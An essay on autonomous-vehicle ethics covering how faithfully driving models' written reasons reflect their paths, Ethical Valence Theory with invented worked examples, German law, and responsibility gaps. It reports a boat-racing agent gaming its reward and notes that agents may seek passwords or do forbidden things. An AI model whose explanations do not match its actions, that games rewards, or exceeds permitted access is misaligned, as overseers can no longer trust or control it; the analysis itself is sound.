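We could find out why a car stopped much more quickly if it produced an explanation. Researchers have been developing vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a path. For example, *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a model for driving through roadworks that writes out its reasoning, picks one of five steering intentions, such as "steer left", and then produces a path of 15 points.

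The way researchers obtain the reasons used in training is one cause for suspicion. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) starts from a recorded drive and extracts what the vehicle did, such as slowing to a halt. Since the same motion can have different causes, it then uses models that process images and text to infer the reason that best fits the scene, without asking the driver. If she stopped to read a message while a pedestrian was nearby, the training data may record that she stopped for the pedestrian. A model trained on such data learns to produce plausible reasons for a movement, which may not be anyone's actual reasons.

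In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons that four models stated affected their driving. They kept the camera images fixed, edited the text a model had written, and let the model go on to produce a path. One edit reversed the decision, so that nudging left because of a truck on the right became nudging right because of a truck on the left. Others negated the decision, replaced it with one from another scene, or deleted the text. For each edit, they measured how far the path moved and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, which served as a control like the coat in the test above. They compared the remaining effect with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

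| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Largest effect of changing its meaning | Path went the way the text said |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | 4% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

The figures are percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras, and ORION's were measured on different scenes from the others. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, but reversing the decision still moved its path less than a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

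This may still be good driving. If the text describes a clear road but the cameras show a child, the car should rely on the cameras. Blanking the cameras is also such a drastic change that most other effects will look small by comparison. But if the path hardly changes when the stated reason does, the stated reason can't explain much about the path.

For the last column, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model had said it would move left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA usually went the way it had said, and on a second set of scenes it did so in 187 of 202. The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The measure may be unfair to them, because a car that moves left to pass a van and then returns to its lane can end up almost where it started.

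AutoVLA's paths nearly always matched its stated direction, yet changing the meaning of its text had little effect, so agreement between words and driving doesn't show that the words guide the driving. The most likely explanation is that the camera images and driving instructions produce both the words and the path, so the two agree even though the words have little influence on the path. Manalu and colleagues report a similar view from Song and colleagues, who trained models with and without written reasoning and suggested that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the planned path.

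In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited images to remove the object named as the reason in a model's text. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original text described nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the edited images, the text described nudging left because of a different vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

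Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have kept going if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how closely their paths matched the recorded driving (*r* = −0.1). Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, the model with the most accurate paths ranked seventh on the questions, so good driving is weak evidence that a model can identify what its driving should depend on.

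Chembu and colleagues also replaced models' reasoning with text that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and found that Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change at all. However, they did this for only one scene. The experiment by Manalu and colleagues deserves more weight because it used hundreds of scenes, and it found that the same model did respond to changes in meaning.

Some researchers have stopped using words for the reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a model that proposes a second of driving, represents how the scene would develop, and continues from there. By default it works through two such sequences before choosing a path. This is closer to deliberation than a caption is, because the model considers alternatives in the same terms it uses to drive. But it produces no sentences to read, so a tester who wanted to know whether the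 child's safety had affected the path would have to change the scene and see whether the path changed.

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour, often sincerely, yet nobody concludes that they never act for reasons. It would be unfair to conclude this about a car just because its captions are unreliable. But the experiments do show that the caption "I stopped because a child ran out" is poor evidence that the car stopped for that reason, let alone for the child's sake.

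### Whether trained systems stay within fixed objectives

Formosa and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI systems are not agents, partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". This conflates the claim that people fix the objective used in training with the claim that the trained system keeps to what those people had in mind. The first is true of the loss and the reward described above, but the second is often false.

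A program trained on a rigid objective can still behave in ways nobody planned. In a well-known example published in 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to try to win the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored more than human players did without ever finishing the race.

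Driving research from 2026 contains less dramatic examples. Developers present a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its driving, but the Alpamayo models' paths often contradicted their reasoning. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes than general-purpose models built on the same language model, which presumably nobody intended.

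The premise is harder still to apply to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Someone who asks an agent to get a piece of software working doesn't list the steps. The agent may decide to install other programs or look for a password, and it may do something its operators had forbidden. It is then pursuing an intermediate goal that nobody gave it, so its objectives aren't rigid in the sense that Formosa and colleagues' argument depends on.

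An agent can escape a limit without having moral reasons for doing so. A bear that learns to open a campsite's food lockers gets past a limit that people set, but people don't think it has committed a moral wrong. An agent that ignored an instruction because following it would hurt someone would be a more interesting case, particularly if it followed the same instruction when no one would be hurt.

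## How a car with no moral claims of its own should weigh harm to people

Even if no car on the road can act for moral reasons, somebody has to decide how cars should drive when a person may get hurt. If a car isn't a moral patient, wrecking it doesn't wrong it, so damage to the car matters only because of how it affects the owner or anyone who needed the ride.

Suppose a child runs out in front of a driverless taxi with nobody on board. If the taxi can miss her only by hitting a wall, it should hit the wall. Many people would forgive a human driver for hesitating, because the crash might kill the driver, but the empty taxi has no life to lose. It has no right of self-defence either. If vandals surround it and smash its sensors, it should stay where it is, since it could escape only by driving into people to protect equipment. A passenger inside would make a difference, because there would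 then be a person to protect.

One of the 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by Germany's Ethics Commission, requires vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The rule mentions animals and property together but doesn't imply that they matter equally. An empty taxi that has to hit either a dog or a lamp post should hit the lamp post, because the dog is a moral patient and the taxi isn't.

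### Whether the car may favour its passenger

People don't have to value everyone's life equally when their own is at stake. If a woman could save five strangers only by dying, most people think she may refuse, because it is her life. A car with no moral claims of its own can't have this permission, so if it may favour its passenger, there must be some other reason.

One possible reason for a car to favour its passenger is that it acts for her. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that a passenger might see the car as her proxy in traffic and expect it to take her side. But a proxy can't have more permission than the person it represents. Although the passenger is allowed to refuse to die for strangers, she is not allowed to mount the pavement and kill a bystander to avoid a lorry, so neither is her car.

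The proxy argument also fits a private car better than a taxi. A taxi passenger has no say in how the software weighs her safety against other people's. The company chooses one setting for the whole fleet, and the government decides whether to allow it. Governments are supposed to value all their citizens' lives equally, so they might have to forbid companies from building in a preference for the passenger's safety, even though a driver could permissibly favor her own.

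A taxi company owes its passengers special care because they have entrusted their safety to it. That duty is a good reason to maintain the brakes, but a much weaker reason to shift danger onto a pedestrian who never agreed to the trip.

Evans and colleagues also have a practical reason for some partiality towards passengers. People may not want cars that might sacrifice them, and if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, avoiding them will lead to more deaths. This argument works only if the cars are safer and people would otherwise avoid them. Even then, it justifies only as much partiality as it takes to get people to use the cars. Evans and colleagues don't ask for much more than this, since they want the passenger's position to be one consideration among several.

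### Whether delegating a harmful act makes it permissible

The usual rules about harming people assume that whoever does the harm has duties. The child's right not to be run over goes with other people's duty not to run her over. Some philosophers have noticed that this leads to a strange result for machines:

1. Someone's right not to be harmed is violated only if an agent breaches a duty.
2. A self-driving car has no duties.
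3. So a car that runs over the child doesn't itself violate her rights.
4. So she has merely had bad luck, as if lightning had struck her.

A related puzzle concerns acts that are wrong partly because of the agent's aims. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a case from a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. The brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car into its path, killing the small car's one passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair think this would be wrong, just as it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. A common explanation is that such acts use someone as a mere means. But the small car doesn't have aims of the relevant kind, so it doesn't use anyone in that sense. If the wrongness depends on the agent's aims, perhaps a company could make a forbidden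 act permissible by getting a machine to do it.

That step doesn't work. The small car does nothing impermissible because nothing is permissible or impermissible for it, but that doesn't give anyone permission to use it. A householder who rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens the shed can't defend herself by saying that the gun had no duties, because she breached her own by setting the trap. Likewise, the small car had no aim, but the engineers who wrote its rule planned to stop runaway vehicles by using other people's passengers.

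Step 4 fails for a similar reason. Even if the car violates no right, the people who put it on the road may have violated one. Judith Thomson's more radical answer is that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objects that a falling boulder can't be under a moral constraint, so it can't violate a right. Whichever of them is correct, people shouldn't release boulders above a footpath.

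The wrong is harder to identify if nobody planned the manoeuvre. A trained driving policy might start using occupied cars to block runaway vehicles although no engineer had thought of it. In that case, nobody intended to use the passenger as a means. The company still had a duty not to expose him to serious danger without good reason, and it may have breached that duty by testing too little. If it tested as thoroughly as anyone could, his death may be closer to bad luck, although someone might still owe his family compensation.

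Delegation can also make the standard stricter. A driver who panics and swerves into a cyclist has an excuse that an engineer who chose that swerve months earlier lacks. The Ethics Commission notes that under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court might not find her culpable after considering her situation. The commission doubts that anyone could turn such judgements, made in hindsight, into general instructions for a machine.

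### Ethical Valence Theory as an algorithm

People still have to write the car's instructions for weighing harm, and Ethical Valence Theory, which Evans and colleagues published in 2020, is one way to do it. Under the theory, every person in or near the car has a claim to safety, but the car has none. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Check for a dilemma.** The car normally drives by a separate method. The ethical procedure starts only if every available action would endanger a passenger, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. Avoiding harm takes priority over obeying traffic rules.
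2. **Identify the claims.** A person's claim is stronger the more badly a collision would hurt them.
3. **Rank the people.** Each person has a "valence", which represents how acceptable the public would find it to protect them.
4. **Estimate the harm.** The program calculates the expected harm to each person from each action.
5. **Apply a moral profile.** This is a rule, chosen by people beforehand, that selects an action using the rankings and the harms.

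As an example, Evans and colleagues rank people by age and type of road user. Pedestrians aged 18 or under come first, then pedestrians aged 65 or over, young people in vehicles, older people in vehicles, other adults on foot and, last, other adults in vehicles. Between groups, the one with more high-ranking members has priority. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the car should respond to individuals' claims without adding them together.

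To estimate harm, they multiply the sudden change in a person's velocity by a number for vulnerability:

*h* = *c* × ‖**v**₁ − **v**₀‖, where *c* = 1/(1 − *P*)

Here **v**₀ is the person's velocity just before the collision, **v**₁ is the velocity just after it, and *P* is the probability that such a collision seriously injures someone. If a collision changes a pedestrian's velocity by 10 metres per second and has a 20% chance of seriously injuring him, the harm is 10/0.8, or 12.5.

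Since the car may not end up where the program aimed it, they then average over the possible results:

*H*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *h*(*s*)

*H*(*a*) is the expected harm to one person from action *a*, *p*(*s*) is the probability that the action leads to result *s*, and *h*(*s*) is the harm that result does to the person. In the simulation, a manoeuvre usually has an 80% chance of going as intended and a 10% chance of veering slightly off course to each side, so a car steered at a wall has some chance of hitting the pedestrian beside the wall.

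They describe two profiles. *Risk-averse altruism* protects whoever has the highest valence, unless the risk to the car's passengers is severe. *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers, unless the risk to anyone with a higher valence is severe. A risk counts as severe when the change in velocity exceeds about 7 metres per second for a pedestrian, or 7.8 for people in a head-on crash.

The profiles' names are misleading, as Evans and colleagues' own simulation shows. A car carrying a child and two adults must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 15 metres per second (34 mph), every crash counts as severe, so risk-averse altruism switches to protecting the passengers and the car runs over the pedestrian. Threshold egoism sends the car into the wall. At half that speed, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic one hits the pedestrian.

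### An example with invented numbers

A simpler case, with invented numbers, shows why this happens. A taxi with one passenger can't stop in time for a pedestrian, who ranks above the passenger. The taxi can brake in a straight line, brake while scraping along a parked van, or steer into a wall. Severity runs from 0 for no injury to 100 for death.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger: chance × severity | Pedestrian: chance × severity | Total expected harm |
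|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 10% × 10 = 1 | 45% × 40 = 18 | 19 |
| Scrape the van | 30% × 20 = 6 | 20% × 40 = 8 | 14 |
| Hit the wall | 40% × 40 = 16 | 5% × 20 = 1 | 17 |

The table has no column for damage to the taxi. Hitting the wall would write the taxi off, but that would matter only in choosing between two manoeuvres that were equally good for the people.

Suppose a risk is severe when the expected harm to a person is over 20. None of the risks in the table is then severe. A car that follows risk-averse altruism therefore chooses the manoeuvre that is best for the pedestrian and hits the wall. A car that follows threshold egoism chooses the one that is best for the passenger and brakes straight. A car that minimises total harm scrapes the van.

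Now suppose the taxi is going fast enough to double the chance and severity of every harm, which makes each expected harm four times as large. Scraping the van now gives the passenger an expected harm of 24, and hitting the wall gives her 64. Both risks are severe, so risk-averse altruism allows the car only to brake straight, which gives the pedestrian an expected harm of 72. Threshold egoism requires the car to avoid severe risks to the pedestrian. That rules out braking straight, and it rules out scraping the van, which would give him an expected harm of 32, so the car has to hit the wall.

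| Rule | Slower taxi | Faster taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hit the wall | Brake straight |
| Threshold egoism | Brake straight | Hit the wall |
| Smallest total harm | Scrape the van | Scrape the van |

The two profiles have a serious weakness. Each protects one person completely until the other person's risk reaches the limit, and then it can switch to protecting the other person. If the passenger's expected harm from hitting the wall rose from 19 to 21, a car following risk-averse altruism would no longer choose the wall, however much worse the alternatives were for the pedestrian. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the switch may seem extreme and that many compromises are possible.

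If the taxi were empty, it should hit the wall at either speed, because with no passenger to harm, nothing would weigh against the pedestrian's safety.

### What the 2023 version changes

In the 2023 version of the theory, Evans and colleagues, who by then rejected the term "artificial moral agent", turn each valence from a place in a ranking into a numerical weight. This lets them use compromises such as minimising the weighted total:

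Σ *w*ᵢ × *H*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *H*ᵢ(*a*) is the expected harm to person *i* from action *a*, and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. In the slower taxi, equal weights favour scraping the van. If the pedestrian's weight is 2 and the passenger's is 1, the totals are 37 for braking, 22 for the van and 18 for the wall, so the taxi hits the wall. If the passenger's weight is 3 and the pedestrian's is 1, the totals are 21, 26 and 49 in the same order, so the taxi brakes in a straight line towards the pedestrian. The passenger's weight is an exact measure of how much the car favours her, which is harder to tell from a profile called "egoism".

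They also describe a contractarian rule, inspired by John Rawls, under which the car minimises the largest expected harm to any one person while keeping other people's harms below a limit. Under this rule the slower taxi would again scrape the van, because the largest harm would be 8, compared with 16 for the wall and 18 for braking. The rule also forbids breaking traffic law or endangering people who had nothing to do with the emergency, such as pedestrians on the pavement. An egalitarian rule penalises options that distribute harm very unequally.

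None of these formulas determines which weights are right. Evans and colleagues suggest agreeing on the best outcome in each of a set of standard cases, then finding weights that produce those outcomes. This seems sensible, though the weights, like the penalties used in training, would only reflect people's moral judgements.

The 2023 version also uses the weights in everyday driving, where the 2020 version left ethics out. It gives each possible movement a penalty for getting close to another road user, and multiplies that penalty by the weight assigned to that person. The car therefore slows down or leaves more room near someone with a stronger claim.

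### Whose preferences the ranking should follow

The theory takes its valences from public opinion, and its example ranking draws on evidence that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and vulnerable. Much of that evidence comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million answers to questions about whom a self-driving car should hit.

Hölzer describes a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that casts doubt on such preferences. When people had to choose, 79.7% preferred to save those of higher social status, but only 12.7% did when they could also answer that the car should treat both sides equally. When the choice was about age, 61.1% chose equal treatment. So at least some of the apparent preferences came from forcing people to choose.

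The study might even cast doubt on the public's preference for saving more people. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% still held this preference when equal treatment was an option. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks they reversed the figures, and that 81.6% wanted equal treatment while only 17.9% wanted to save more lives. If he is right, the public doesn't clearly support saving the greater number, let alone ranking people by age.

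Ranking people by age also has a practical problem, since the ranking is useless if the car often mistakes short adults for children. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a car's software could detect features such as age and gender, but Hölzer says that current systems can't do this reliably and sometimes can't even tell how many people are present. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student.

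### What Germany forbids

A car that used the example ranking would also break the rules that Germany's Ethics Commission proposed. In unavoidable accidents, those rules prohibit any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Evans and colleagues, who knew of this prohibition, suggested in 2020 that a ranking by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, might still be acceptable.

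The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, yet it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These positions seem to conflict, since a car that swerves away from three people towards one apparently offsets the one against the three. Distinguishing a policy from a choice of victim might reconcile them. Lowering the speed of every taxi in a city reduces everyone's risk without singling anyone out, whereas programming a car to steer towards one particular man to save three others singles him out. But a general rule to swerve towards smaller groups is also a policy, and people who often walk alone could complain that it puts them at a disadvantage.

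Under another of the commission's rules, people involved in creating the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. This limits how far a car may favour its passengers. A taxi that hit someone on the pavement to save its passenger would plainly break the rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking, since he helped to create the danger.

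The commission thought that nobody could write a program for choosing between one human life and another that was beyond ethical question. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But leaving the case out of the program is still a decision, because the car will do something anyway. If a company knows the car will brake without swerving, it has accepted the consequences.

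The German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today, and some of them are now law. Hölzer summarises what the 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving requires of a car's accident-avoidance system:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must take account of their importance and put human life first.
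- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

These requirements rule out ranking people by age, but they leave open whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting two, and how much risk a passenger should bear for a pedestrian. One could therefore argue that all three rules in the invented example comply, provided that the pedestrian's higher rank wasn't based on a personal characteristic.

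*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes the law as it stood in late May. A 2017 Act allows Level 3 cars, and a 2021 Act allows Level 4 vehicles in officially approved areas. A 2022 ordinance, amended by an Act of May 2026, contains the detailed approval rules for Level 4. Neither level is in wide use. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand.

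### Why everyday risk matters more

Engineers often object that cars will hardly ever face a choice like the taxi's. Katherine Evans, the lead author of both versions of Ethical Valence Theory, now largely agrees. In *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, a set of slides for a 2025 symposium, Evans (2025) tells people to "stop talking about the trolley problem" and includes ordinary driving among the subjects that deserve attention.

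Hölzer argues that in an emergency a car should brake by default rather than swerve. A swerving car may lose grip, roll over or hit someone its sensors missed, and the program can't estimate these risks well. The invented table gave exact probabilities, which no real car has. If there were a fair chance of an unseen child behind the van, scraping the van would no longer look like the best choice.

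This is a strong argument for present-day cars, but braking by default isn't neutral between passengers and pedestrians. Hölzer cites a United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, doesn't cause another collision, and doesn't force another vehicle into unmanageable braking. If the first condition means that swerving must be as safe for each group separately, the car can't swerve when that would add even a small risk for its passengers, however much it would reduce the harm to a pedestrian. In the invented example, scraping the van would raise the passenger's expected harm from 1 to 6, so the taxi would have to brake straight, and the pedestrian's expected harm would be 18 instead of 8.

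The same question of who should bear the risk comes up far more often in ordinary driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of 4,000 taxis each pass 50 cyclists a day, which makes 73 million passes a year. A pass at one metre has a 1 in 10 million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist, and a pass at a metre and a half has a 1 in 50 million chance. The closer distance would cause about seven serious injuries a year, and the wider one about one and a half. Passing closer would save passengers a few seconds whenever a taxi would otherwise have to wait for a wider gap. A company that chose the closer distance would be trading cyclists' safety for passengers' time, even though no single pass looks like a dilemma.

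Hölzer points out that a system could reduce crashes overall while moving risk from people in cars to people outside them. The total number of crashes can hide this shift. To show whether it had happened, a company would have to report injuries separately for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

The 2023 version of Ethical Valence Theory can represent this, because its weights affect how close a car gets to people. But taking those weights from opinions about whom to save in a crash would be a mistake. If adults had lower weights because people prefer to save the young, the taxis would leave every adult cyclist less room every day, which could hurt many more people than a biased rule for rare emergencies.

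A car can be right to leave a child more room because she is at greater risk, not because her life is worth more. She is more likely to wobble, and Hölzer notes that small people are harder for sensors to detect. The commission's ban on distinguishing people by age applies to accidents that a car can't avoid, so it doesn't stop a taxi from slowing down near a school. If the taxi ignored age altogether, children would be in more danger than adults.

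## Who answers for the harm a self-driving car does

A self-driving taxi may some day kill a child, however carefully the company decided how its taxis should treat people. Her parents will want to know who did this, and they may want more than money. A careless human driver could go to prison, and he could tell them how sorry he was.

Suppose the taxi is a moral agent but not a moral patient, so it did something wrong but nobody can wrong it. The company could switch it off or retrain it, but it is less clear whether anyone could punish it, blame it or get an apology from it.

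### What people could do to a car that had done wrong

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks what it would take to punish a machine for a war crime. We could dock its wages if it earned any, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. Sparrow doesn't think any of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered and its suffering moved us as a person's does. If we later learned that another machine had committed the crime, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished.

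A being we can wrong in this way is a moral patient. So if Sparrow is right, nobody could punish an agent that wasn't a patient. He also thinks that nothing can be morally responsible unless we can at least imagine punishing or rewarding it. On his view, then, the taxi couldn't be responsible for the child's death, even if it could weigh moral considerations as well as an adult can.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, distinguishes being responsible from being someone whom others can hold responsible. She imagines machines that meet every condition for moral agency but have no experiences. They differ from people in two ways. They aren't moral patients, and they have at most functional equivalents of the emotions people feel. The first difference assumes that patienthood requires consciousness, but someone who rejects that assumption can still accept the second.

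In the longer version in her thesis, Semler says that the first asymmetry would let us do almost anything to these machines. We could destroy one after a single offence, or punish it for something it hadn't done, if doing so had good results. But it is hard to see why we should call this punishment. When one taxi makes a mistake and the company changes the software in thousands of others, Sparrow would presumably call the change maintenance, which seems the better word.

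The second asymmetry limits what blame can achieve. If the point of blame is to improve behaviour, we could blame the taxi whenever that worked. But people who blame someone usually want them to feel guilty too. Semler discusses an argument by Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess that a company can do everything guilt makes people do, such as admitting fault, making amends and changing its ways, without feeling anything. She agrees this is sometimes enough. After an oil spill, though, she thinks people also want someone to feel bad, which the company as a whole can't do.

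An apology from the taxi would have the same defect. It could say that it should have braked sooner, and it could brake sooner next time, but the parents would know that it didn't feel sorry and might find the message insulting. The same words would mean something different from an engineer who had lain awake over their daughter's death.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If the taxi can't answer for the death, the parents will turn to the people behind it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it. Sparrow thinks that sufficiently autonomous weapons would create such gaps. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for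 blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, if it learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders don't determine what it does.
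- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because no one could answer for the deaths they cause. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow's closest human example is a child soldier. The child makes decisions that his commander doesn't control, but he doesn't understand enough to be responsible for them. Sparrow expects machines to be in the same position for a long time. The distinction in Semler's thesis between deontic and responsible moral agents fits this position. A *deontic* moral agent can act wrongly, which requires intentional action and moral concepts. A *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame, which requires responsiveness to moral reasons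 and moral understanding as well. A machine that was only a deontic agent could do wrong without being to blame.

But the child soldier seems a poor example of a gap. If an officer hands a ten-year-old a rifle and the boy shoots a villager, most people will blame the officer more than if an adult had pulled the trigger. The officer knew the boy couldn't be trusted with that decision and gave it to him anyway. Similarly, a company that puts an unpredictable car on the road knowingly takes a risk, as Johnson argued about programs that learn.

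Nyholm (2017) makes a similar point in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* about a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Nobody can predict what it will do, but anyone who knows this and uses it can be responsible for the harm. Unpredictability therefore isn't enough to create a responsibility gap, and the machine would have to be an agent in some stronger sense.

Sparrow doesn't really disagree. He compares existing weapons to artillery, and his argument is about future machines that act on goals of their own. A robotaxi gets its destination from a passenger and its objectives from engineers, so for now it is like artillery too.

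### Danaher's retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher is more interested in everyday robots than in war, and he doesn't object to people using them. He starts with a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, is to blame for it, and has to pay compensation and go to jail. When a robot causes the injury, these may not all apply to the same party.

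Compensation is the easier part to fix. To win a negligence case, the victim often has to show that the company could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which may be impossible if a trained model did something nobody expected. But legislators can make the company pay whether or not it was at fault, or they can set up an insurance fund. Neither would satisfy people who want to see someone punished. Danaher's argument that this wish will often go unsatisfied runs roughly as follows:

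1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm.
3. So people will want to punish the robots or those who made them.
4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. So there will be a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody is an appropriate target.

For the first step, he cites experiments in which people punished others for breaking a group's norms even when they lost something by doing so. He also cites Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people may say they favour deterrence but in practice match punishment to blameworthiness.

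The fourth step depends on how much fault punishment requires. Danaher thinks it requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The programmers of a learning system may be guilty of none of these three. Because large teams build such systems, each person's share of any blame may also be far too small to match the harm.

It is odd to call this a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it unfairly. Danaher accepts this, and says that the mismatch is between what people want and what anyone deserves. He worries that it could lead to scapegoating. In reply, *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the wish for retribution comes from a kind of moral intuition that we have reason to distrust. That might persuade a philosopher, but a victim's parents could accept the argument and still want somebody punished,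 so the danger of scapegoating would remain.

The gap isn't unique to robots either. If a driver has an unpredictable heart attack and his car kills a child, her parents may want to punish someone even though nobody deserves it. Robots would make such cases more common only if the companies behind them were usually blameless. Danaher is right that making an autonomous machine isn't reckless in itself. But a company that ignores reports that its taxis fail to detect children near parked vans may be grossly negligent, even if nobody foresaw the particular crash.

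Danaher considers two ways of closing the gap. One is to let people blame the robot. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and people might get similar satisfaction from punishing a robot. Danaher cites a study by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. He objects that this would be a dangerous trick, since companies could design robots to attract blame that the companies deserve.

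The other proposal is for senior managers to accept responsibility in advance for what their robots do, as military commanders do for their troops. This might make them more careful about what they release. It could also mean punishing a manager for something she could not have prevented, which was Sparrow's worry about holding the commanding officer responsible.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whose work Nyholm discusses, would spread the responsibility among everyone who uses self-driving cars. They fear that blaming manufacturers would discourage them from developing the cars. They also think it unfair to expect users to watch the road for something that hardly ever happens. Nor do they think it fair to single out the users whose cars hit someone, because all users take the same risk. They therefore propose that all users pay through a tax or compulsory insurance. This is a reasonable way to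 compensate the parents, but as Nyholm says, it gives them nobody to punish.

### Nyholm's answer

Nyholm thinks that these worries start from a mistaken picture of a car that acts on its own. He does regard self-driving cars as agents, and he distinguishes four kinds of agency, each of which a being may have only within a limited area such as driving:

- *Basic agency* is pursuing goals in a way that responds to the surroundings. A simple robot that finds objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has it.
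- *Principled agency* also involves following rules, as footballers do while trying to score.
- *Supervised and deferential agency* is principled agency under an authority who can step in, such as a referee.
- *Responsible agency* involves understanding criticism of what one does, and either defending it or changing it.

A self-driving car has the first three kinds of agency. It uses its sensors to get to a destination, it follows traffic rules, and either the person inside or the engineers can intervene. It doesn't have the fourth because it can't discuss the reasons for what it did. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, but Nyholm's argument about responsibility would still hold if they were right.

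He then distinguishes acting alone from acting together. A small girl playing with her toys while her father watches is acting alone, because playing was her idea. If he asks her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, they are acting together, even though she does most of the work. A self-driving car is always acting together with people, because the passenger decides where to go, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely and lawfully the car should get there.

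| | Car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision |
| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Can act alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can act together with others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in joint action | No | No | Yes |

Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult is supervising it. For the same reason, Nyholm thinks we should hold people responsible for what a car does under their authority.

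Nyholm doesn't claim to settle which people are responsible for the harm a self-driving car does. On Valentine's Day 2016, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted "some responsibility" and promised to make its software better at predicting large vehicles. That May, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible, but it also promised to improve the sensors. Nyholm thinks both companies' answers can make sense. If the person in the car is supervising it, that person is responsible, but if the makers monitor the car and keep adjusting how it drives, they are mainly responsible.

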